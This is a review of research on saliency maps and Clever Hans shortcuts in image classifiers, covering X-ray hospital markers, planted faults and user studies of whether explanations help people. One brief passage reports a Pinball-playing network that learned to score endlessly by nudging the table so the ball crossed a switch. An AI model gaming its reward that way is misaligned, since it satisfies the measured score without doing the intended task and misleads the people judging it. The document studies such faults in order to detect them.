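Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They tested a neural network and an older kind of classifier, which used Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the neural network's layer-wise relevance propagation map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag giving their source.

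The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Pfungst showed in 1911 that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been picking up cues from the questioner's posture. Researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answer from a spurious feature.

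Looking through maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, a program that makes a map for every picture in a class and groups similar maps together. It found four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

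SpRAy then exposed a fault in the neural network too. For some aeroplane pictures, the maps highlighted the borders. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this.

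The researchers also made maps for a network that played the video game *Pinball*. After long training, the maps no longer highlighted the flippers. When they watched these games, they saw that the network was scoring endlessly by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch.

### Hospital marks on X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 (guessing gives 0.5) on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

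The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Other parts of the images also contained clues. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

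These maps explain the network that names hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. To test whether pneumonia networks exploit differences between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
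| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more closely the diagnosis was correlated with the hospital, the better the network did on X-rays from the same hospitals and the worse it did on X-rays from other hospitals. This is good evidence that such networks use the hospital as a clue, but it does not show how much they use the tokens in particular.

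DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks as several other teams had, with positive X-rays from different sources than the negative ones. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

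The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Adding a marker of the kind more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and adding the other kind lowered them. To control for the effect of pasting, they also swapped random patches of the same size, and doing so had significantly less effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. The model changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. Unlike a heat map, the generated X-rays showed what had to change as well as where.

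This kind of investigation is needed even when a network has been tested at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that some potential shortcuts, such as the patient's position, appeared in both their collections. A network that relies on these shortcuts can do well at a new hospital for the wrong reason.

### Faults in models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now start from a large model that someone else trained without class labels, and a fault in that model can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults by examining why a model treats two images as similar.

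The models they examined turn each image into a list of numbers. Multiplying the corresponding numbers for two images and adding the results gives their similarity. If one X-ray gives 2 and 1, and another gives 3 and 1, their similarity is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the first number in each list comes entirely from text printed on the X-ray, the text accounts for 6 of the 7. The researchers' method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each pair of regions, one from each image, contributes to the similarity, and draws lines between the pairs that contribute most.

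They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the lines connected pieces of text. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified every test X-ray from the NIH, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from the more varied second collection. This is consistent with the classifier relying on text, which appeared on both positive and negative X-rays in that collection.

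Using BiLRP, the researchers found that CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. They added a logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer helped to distinguish one type of truck from another. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of an ordinary network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. After they removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, the CLIP classifier's accuracy was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with the logo.

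The evidence from fish photographs is less clear. BiLRP showed that three models responded to the people in the pictures rather than to the fish. The accuracy of classifiers built on these models fell by 2.7 to 7.5 percentage points on pictures that included people. But the accuracy of the ordinary network also fell, by 2 points, so those pictures may have been harder to classify.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a program that finds manufacturing defects by comparing each product's picture with pictures of faultless products. Its maps highlighted the defects but also irrelevant background pixels. Further analysis traced the background contribution to very fine detail. The researchers then resized the pictures with better software, which smoothed out some of this detail, and the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects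 and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every picture before analysis solved most of the problem and brought the F1 score to 0.93.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found Clever Hans effects, in at least some cases, in every defect or anomaly detector it tested. Kauffmann and colleagues nevertheless describe their later work as the first demonstration of these effects in learning without labels.

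### Planted faults

These successes do not show how often maps miss faults, because researchers cannot publish faults they never find. They can measure the miss rate by planting faults and checking whether the maps reveal them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 methods on several kinds of fault:

| Planted fault | What the maps showed |
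|---|---|
| Every bird in the training data against a sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | Strong emphasis on the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Much the same map for an image whether its label had been right or wrong |
| Random weights in the upper layers | Almost no change with guided backpropagation and some similar methods |
| Images of a kind the network had not been trained on | In some cases, maps that looked like those from a suitable network |

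The first fault was the kind that maps had revealed in the earlier cases. The network relied on the backgrounds, since it could distinguish empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy. But the maps' scores depended on the ideal map they were compared with. When the ideal map had a uniformly bright background and a dark animal, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had the lowest similarity scores, 0.06 and 0.08. When the researchers adjusted it to allow some parts of the background to matter more than others, these two methods had the highest scores, 0.89 and 0.98.

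The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predicted labels and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. They rejected classifiers with the last three kinds of fault, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. They were less certain about the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound classifier. Most testers said the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier.

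### Testers who do not know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined a harder case, in which the tester, unlike the researchers in these experiments, does not know what was planted. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and added one of three features to every image of a child before puberty: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding the feature to one class in each.

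They first confirmed that each faulty network relied on the planted feature by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class that went with it. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did.

They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the planted feature. These are the results for the hand X-rays, where 1 means identical:

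| Network and image | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Relies on the blur, blur present | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound network, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps revealed reliance on the tag much better than reliance on the blur, but they also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. An engineer who suspects the tag and looks only at tagged X-rays will therefore often see a map that seems to confirm the suspicion, even when it is wrong. *Feature salience* (2026), which uses watermarks and changes in lightness, similarly concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how much it reveals about the correct answer.

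An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these images, the gradient maps of faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar (0.37), so the fault altered the maps. But an engineer rarely has a sound version of the same network for comparison, and without one cannot tell that the maps have changed.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a more encouraging result from a test with a planted marker. In the training data, a small white square appeared in the top left corner of every car image and no cat image. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was always on the square when it was present. When it was absent, the brightest point was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for gradient maps. A bright patch over an empty corner is odd enough to make an engineer curious. But this was a simple task with two classes,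 and the textbook warns that the maps help only "if you know to check".

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people for their 2022 study, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told some participants about possible spurious features and told the others nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Participants rejected it, with a median of 2, only when they had been told about possible spurious features and also saw the results of a concept test, which measures how sensitive a class score is to something the tester has named, such as a tag.

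A concept test requires the tester to think of the right concept first, and it failed to detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure of success and offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown spurious features. Even so, a heat map is poorly suited to a feature that has no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative X-rays of a public COVID-19 collection. It found them with networks designed to detect one such property each, not with heat maps.

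### From a suspicion to a repair

The successful cases followed much the same procedure, though few included every step:

1. Make maps for many images, including some with unusual features, and look for bright areas that should not matter.
2. State the suspicion so that a test can refute it, for example "the tag makes the network predict an earlier stage of development".
3. Remove the feature from images that have it and add it to images that do not. As a control, make an equally large change somewhere else.
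4. Measure how often the output changes over many images.
5. Repair the data or the model, then test it on images in which the feature no longer goes with the label.

Suppose an engineer pastes a hospital tag onto 1,000 hand X-rays, and 870 predictions switch to the class associated with the tag. Pasting a blank patch of the same size switches only 30. The tag itself therefore caused most of the changes, whether or not the original saliency map was faithful.

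An imperfect map can still be useful to an engineer who can test what it suggests. Suppose an engineer looks at some maps and suspects ten faults in a network, of which only two are real. If each test takes a few minutes of computing, the engineer soon finds both and wastes only eight short tests. Someone who saw the same maps but could not run the tests could not tell the two real faults from the eight false alarms.

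When the maps miss a fault, they give engineers no suspicion to test, so engineers also need other sources of suspicions, such as separate accuracy figures for each hospital. Zech and colleagues found that their network could tell emergency department X-rays from inpatient X-rays with 100% accuracy. They realised only after looking through the images themselves that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that one stored its images with the colours inverted.

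Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) found in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* that developers looking for faults in image classifiers combined visual and textual explanations in no standard order. They recommended software that guides developers. Without such guidance, developers can easily stop at the first map that fits a theory they already favour. In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn and colleagues also recommended specialised training.

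Looking at only a few maps can also give a misleading impression of how a model usually behaves. SpRAy addresses this by grouping the maps. *Shared Interest* (2022) describes a way to measure how much each map overlaps with the area that a person considers relevant. The engineer can then sort thousands of images by this overlap and start with the most surprising. A poor overlap is only a reason to investigate, because either the model or the map could be at fault.

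A fault can be hard to repair even after a test confirms it. If nearly all the images of a class contain the spurious feature, the model has few examples without it to learn from. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that this shortage also makes the model harder to evaluate. When all the COVID-19 X-rays come from one source and all the others from elsewhere, the engineer may have to collect new data.

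Another approach is to penalise the model during training if its maps highlight the wrong area. But the model may then produce better-looking maps while still relying on the same feature. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) therefore uses planted patches, backgrounds and colour casts to test whether the model's behaviour changes, as well as whether its maps look plausible.

People without machine-learning training can help repair a model if they have a suitable way to act on an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a text classifier that labeled online posts as Christian or atheist. It was 94% accurate on posts from the original collection but only 57% on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on email headers and the names of frequent posters. Online workers saw the words that LIME marked as important and deleted those they considered irrelevant, and the researchers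 retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, each taking a worker 3.6 minutes on average, the classifier did much better on the websites. The workers could delete a word like "Posting" from the training data with a click, but there is no such simple way to act on a bright patch in a photograph.

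## What happens when non-specialists use saliency maps

Most people who see a saliency map cannot test it, so it helps them only if it improves their judgement. Researchers check this by comparing how well people do a task with and without maps.

### How researchers measure usefulness

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews experiments in which people use saliency maps. It separates AI-focused tasks, such as predicting the model's output or spotting its bias, from image-focused tasks, such as using the model's help to name a bird or find a tumour.

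Studies usually measure how often people correctly predict the model's output, notice its errors, or reach the right decision with its help. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) expresses the benefit as a ratio. If people predict a classifier's output correctly 60% of the time without studying maps and 75% of the time after studying them, the maps have a utility of 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25.

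People who get a model's advice and a saliency map may do better than people who get neither simply because the advice is good. To isolate the effect of the map, the control group has to get the same advice without the map.

Many studies ask people instead how much they trust the model or how satisfied they are with the explanation. These ratings can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose that a bird classifier is right about 70 of 100 photographs, and a user accepts or rejects each label:

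| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 30 | 15 | 26 |
| All labels accepted | 75 | 93 |
| Right decisions | 75 | 71 |

In this invented case, the user accepts more labels with the maps and would probably report more trust, but makes fewer right decisions.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and automatic scores in one experiment. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 classes of photograph, they studied three maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy, and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

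| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |

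The ratings of the three methods did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of accuracy, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation, the method whose maps hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, came first on four of seven automatic measures. Someone choosing a method by its automatic scores would therefore have picked a less useful one, and the ratings would not have helped them choose. The experiment had no group without maps, so it does not show whether any of the three methods helped. More than 96% of the participants felt they had understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but participants were wrong about more than a third of the individual photographs. They would have been wrong about half by guessing.

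In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people worked with a language model's answers to questions about a text, many of them with the supposedly important words highlighted. People who trusted the model less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally did better. Half of the answers were wrong by design, which rewarded distrust, so the relationship might weaken or reverse with a more accurate model.

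### What 68 studies found

Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and found 68 studies in 52 publications. At least 61.8% of the studies tested laypeople, mostly recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Another 16.2% did not describe their participants but probably tested laypeople too. The review counts the outcomes of the 47 studies that had a control condition without explanations:

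| Outcome reported | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| Some benefit | 55.3% |
| Some null effect | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because maps can help with one kind of image but not another in the same study. A study in which maps helped a lot overall but hurt in one condition counts once in each row. The figures therefore show that results are mixed, but not how large the average effect is.

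The task explains much of the variation. Maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in the model, as in the debugging experiments with planted faults, and rarely when they had to classify images. Müller attributes this to saliency maps containing information about location and little else. If a model relies on a watermark, a map that highlights the watermark largely identifies the bias. Someone trying to name a bird can usually see where the bird is, but needs to know what distinguishes it from similar species.

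The benefit of saliency maps also depended on whether the model was right. In AI-focused tasks, maps mostly helped when the model was wrong, since a strange map can alert people to an error they would not have expected. In image-focused tasks, maps helped only when the model was right, because they then drew attention to parts of the image worth looking at.

The review's evidence is uneven. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Most tested convolutional networks such as ResNet and VGG, so they provide little evidence about newer models that describe images in words. The distinction between image-focused and AI-focused tasks is also unclear. Müller classes deciding whether a word matches part of an image as image-focused and deciding whether to accept a model's label as AI-focused, but concedes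 that the two tasks have the same structure.

Reviews of explanations in general are no more encouraging. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered many kinds of data and explanation. According to Pafla and colleagues, it found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and adding explanations to AI advice brought no significant improvement. Müller reports that only two or three of those studies concerned image classification, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about saliency maps in particular.

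### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, the participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, six right and six wrong. Half the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were predicting for, so they had to generalize from the examples.

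Participants predicted correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without them, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Even with maps, they predicted only 49.2% of the network's false alarms and 43.8% of its misses. Both groups were too optimistic, expecting the network to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs the researchers had chosen.

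The maps did change what people thought about. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants with maps named parts of the animal, such as legs, tail and outline, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% without maps. They mentioned colour and background less often. This focus could mislead people when contrast or lighting causes an error, because a map cannot identify either as the cause. Maps also don't explain misses. If the network fails to find a cat, the map for "cat" shows that there was little evidence for one, but not what was missing.

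In another experiment, maps made predictions worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, recruited 150 online workers. They told the workers what a photograph showed and that a network had misclassified it, and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer from five labels. The other four labels came at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the better controlled of their two tests, separate groups of workers judged the same 200 photographs:

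| Probable cause of the network's error | Photographs | Right guesses without maps | Right guesses with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network considered only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| Network chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| Wrong class looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| Network inferred the object from its surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| All photographs, including six with faulty labels | 200 | 73% | 63% |

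The small gains in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but the losses were. An earlier test showed a similar overall fall, from 81% to 73%, although most of its workers took part in both conditions, which used different photographs.

Because the alternatives were random, workers could often find the answer by asking which label fitted the picture best, and the maps may have distracted them from this strategy. Workers also saw five maps at once, made with three methods, so the experiment does not show that a single map would be equally harmful. One result fits poorly with Müller's general pattern. In the fourth row, the network predicted a shower curtain because it recognised a bathroom. A map ought to help with errors of this kind, but accuracy on them fell by 18 percentage points, though this figure comes from only 18 photographs.

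Colin and colleagues looked for conditions under which maps do help. They tested 1,150 online workers, each on one of three problems. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with a network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. The map groups saw maps only while studying, so the maps could not reveal the answers during the test. A control group saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, computed without using the network, in case any coloured picture made people pay more attention.

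One problem was a version of the husky and wolf task, with a network that relied on the background. Another was to tell apart the leaves of two plant families that differ in details such as their veins and edges. In the third, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the predictions that people saw were wrong. These are the average scores over the three tests, for some of the methods:

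| Maps seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Conspicuous areas (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by a third on the husky task, in an experiment with the proper control group the original lacked. The gradient and SmoothGrad helped significantly on the leaf task, but no method helped on the fox task.

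Colin and colleagues found no evidence that the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated than the others. Across all three tasks, methods with better deletion scores were not more useful, and may have been slightly less so. They also found that the more similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes, the less the maps helped. They concluded that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. This explanation is plausible, but each task used only one pair of classes, and the network's error rate also differed between the foxes and the leaves.

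The bias in the husky task is easy to explain with a heat map because the snow fills a visible area. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested a bias with no particular location. They trained a fair face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased models on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people each made 32 comparisons between layer-wise relevance propagation maps from a fair and a biased model.

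When the training data had lacked side views of dark-skinned faces, people chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When it had lacked side views of light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence did not reliably follow the fairness of the models. The maps thus failed to help people identify the fair model, and in the second comparison misled them. The models' flaw was a gap in their training data, which does not correspond to any part of a photograph that a map could highlight.

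### Deciding whether to believe a label

Users of a finished product more often have to decide whether to accept a label. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies of explanations for image classifiers with 50 online participants each. In one task, people saw a photograph with one explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to use the explanations and not their own knowledge. With Grad-CAM maps, the results were:

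| Task | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Everyday objects: believed the prediction | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Birds: picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Everyday objects: picked the correct class out of four | 51.2% | 30.0% |

People believed about two thirds of the wrong bird predictions and only slightly more of the right ones. When the network was wrong and they had to choose between four classes, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. They were better at identifying the bird the network had chosen, with an accuracy of 53.6%. The maps apparently gave them some information about the network's choice, but hardly any about whether it was correct.

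Kim and colleagues attribute the high rate of belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already assumes. The study cannot show that the maps caused this belief, because it had no comparison group without explanations. With the class names hidden, people in such a group would have had no basis for their answers. Participants may simply have expected a computer program to be right.

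Participants still liked the explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 when they learned their scores.

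Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a control group. They asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject a network's labels. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and some also saw a heat map. A third of the test images were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third had been subtly altered by the researchers to fool the network. The share of right decisions was:

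| Additional information | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (a masking method) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |

The only significant effect of a heat map in this table was harmful, and it came from extremal perturbation on dog breeds. Few laypeople know the breeds well enough to spot a wrong label, and a bright patch on the dog's body does not reveal the error. For altered dog photographs, any visual explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes.

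Results were better for unaltered photographs of everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how often decisions would be right if easy and hard photographs occurred in their usual proportions. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score would be right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heat map up to 88.8%. However, the map made without the network gave a similar gain, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object and not from explaining the network. For dog breeds, people with heat maps did worse than the automatic rule. Showing three similar training photographs often worked better than a heat map, even for the 11 machine-learning researchers in a small follow-up.

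The main mistake people make in these experiments is to treat a well-placed map as proof that the answer is correct. A classifier that confuses two species of sparrow uses the part of the image showing the bird whether its label is right or wrong. Suppose that the bright patch falls on the bird for 90% of correct labels and 85% of wrong ones, and that 70% of all labels are correct. Seeing the patch on the bird then raises the probability that the label is correct only from 70% to 71%, which gives a viewer little reason to feel reassured.

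In several studies in Müller's review, people relied too much on the model, as this misreading would lead them to do. Maps made them agree with the model more often without making their own answers more accurate. In a 2023 experiment by Cau and colleagues, maps increased agreement with low-confidence predictions and reduced agreement with high-confidence ones, the reverse of what a careful user would do. Other studies suggest that the easier a map is to use, the more readily people copy the model's mistakes. People also could not always tell from the maps whether a model had used the object in the picture or a caption printed on it.

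### Doctors, sonar operators and chess players

Domain experts should be harder to mislead, since they can check a highlighted area against what they know. Only six of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested them, and saliency maps usually did not make these experts more accurate.

Müller reports that in a 2019 study of retinal images by Sayres and colleagues, saliency maps helped doctors recognise disease when it was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy eyes. The maps helped only when the model was right. Any gain over the model working alone is also hard to credit to the maps, because doctors who got the model's advice without them showed similar gains.

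The harm to healthy patients could outweigh the benefit in screening, where most people do not have the disease. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. If maps help doctors find five more of these cases but cause false diagnoses in another 2% of the 950 healthy patients, 19 more healthy people are misdiagnosed. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to judge a medical aid.

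Results were similar for other experts. In a 2023 study by Jungmann and colleagues, saliency maps alone did not improve diagnoses, but maps combined with the model's predictions and confidence scores did, so the improvement may have come from the predictions. Richard and colleagues (2023) found that maps did not make specialists more accurate at finding mines in sonar images, and Müller lists the study among those in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them. Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced chess players maps of the board to help them choose a move. One method helped them considerably, but two others made them play worse by highlighting too few or too many squares. When a map did not highlight an important piece, players tended to overlook it.

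Older research gives some reason to expect saliency maps to help more when the task is to find something in an image. People who inspect mammograms or luggage find more targets when a system correctly highlights them, and miss more when it highlights the wrong place. A heat map shows location, so it suits the search for a small lesion in a large scan. But Müller had to leave out the existing studies of this kind because they compared people who had both the model and its maps with people who had neither. We therefore still don't know whether the map adds anything to the model's advice in the medical task where it seems most likely to help.

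### Colours, detail and distorted maps

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better graphics could keep people from misreading saliency maps. They showed 455 participants, some with visual impairments, heat maps from three methods in three colour scales: blue through white to red, a softer blue and red, and Cividis, which was designed for people with impaired colour vision.

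Performance was similar across the groups, but people with visual impairments were less confident. The Cividis colour scale did not close this gap and sometimes widened it. Across all groups, participants were right 51.4% of the time on average, but reported 73% confidence. They answered yes in about 70% of the cases where yes was right and in 67% of those where it was wrong. They apparently could not extract the answer from the maps at all, a more basic problem than poor visibility, which a clearer colour scale can improve.

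The design of a saliency map may matter more to specialists than to non-specialists. In a 2024 study by Famiglini and colleagues, which Müller describes, radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more expert radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones, while the less expert did better with ordinary heat maps than with maps that used red and blue to mark the presence or absence of a fracture. Each of these design features affected only one of the two groups.

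Even severe distortion of a saliency map often makes no difference. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces, with help from a model. Normal saliency maps did not improve the estimates, and distorted ones did not make them worse. Knowing that a model looked at the wrinkles does not help people estimate an age from them. Müller concludes that the quality of a map can matter only if the task requires the kind of information maps contain. Well-placed maps can do more harm than distorted ones, because they make people more inclined to agree with the model whether or not it is right.

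### Learning to tell similar categories apart

The clearest benefit for laypeople comes from using maps to teach. A learner tries to name what is in a picture, then sees the right answer and a map of the area that distinguishes this category from similar ones. Later, the learner names new pictures without help. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) both found that maps during training improved accuracy on the new pictures. In the latter study, people who had seen real maps also did better than people who had seen randomly chosen areas, so the benefit depended at least partly on which areas were highlighted.

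Both studies also used special strategies for choosing which pictures to show. Müller notes that such combinations usually worked better than standard maps alone, so maps are probably only part of a good course. But the leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues also suggests that maps help people learn, and it used no such strategy. Its participants were asked to predict a network's output, but because the network could tell the two plant families apart, they were in effect learning some botany. After 15 examples with SmoothGrad maps, they predicted the network's answer 86.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% for people who studied the same examples without maps.

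Maps work well here because the learner's problem is knowing where to look. A beginner may not think to look at a leaf's veins or edge, but these are easy to compare once someone points them out. The fox maps failed because the relevant parts were still hard to tell apart after people knew where they were.

The learner also does not have to decide each time whether to believe the model, because a teacher can select pictures that the model classifies correctly and check the maps in advance. That check is essential because if a network recognised wolves by the snow, people would learn from its maps to do the same.

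## What an explanation must give a lay user

A saliency map answers few of the questions that someone whose insurer has refused a claim is likely to have. This person must decide whether the refusal was wrong and what to do about it. They have only one case, whereas people who study leaves using saliency maps can test what they have learned on the next leaf.

### A refused claim

Suppose a hailstorm dents a car and the owner sends the insurer a photograph. The policy covers hail but not older damage. A classifier labels the photograph "hail" or "old damage", and the insurer's software refuses the claim if the probability of "old damage" is above 0.6. The classifier gives this photograph 0.73. The owner receives a refusal with a saliency map, in which a warm-colored patch covers one dent and its brown rim. The classifier has mistaken mud on the rim for rust.

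| The owner's question | What the map offers | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the evidence? | The dent and its rim | The rim of the dent |
| Which property counted? | Nothing | The brown colour |
| Did it count for or against the claim? | An answer with some methods only | Against |
| What was the rule? | Nothing | Refusal above 0.6; this photograph got 0.73 |
| What would have changed the result? | Nothing | A clean rim, which would have given 0.27 |

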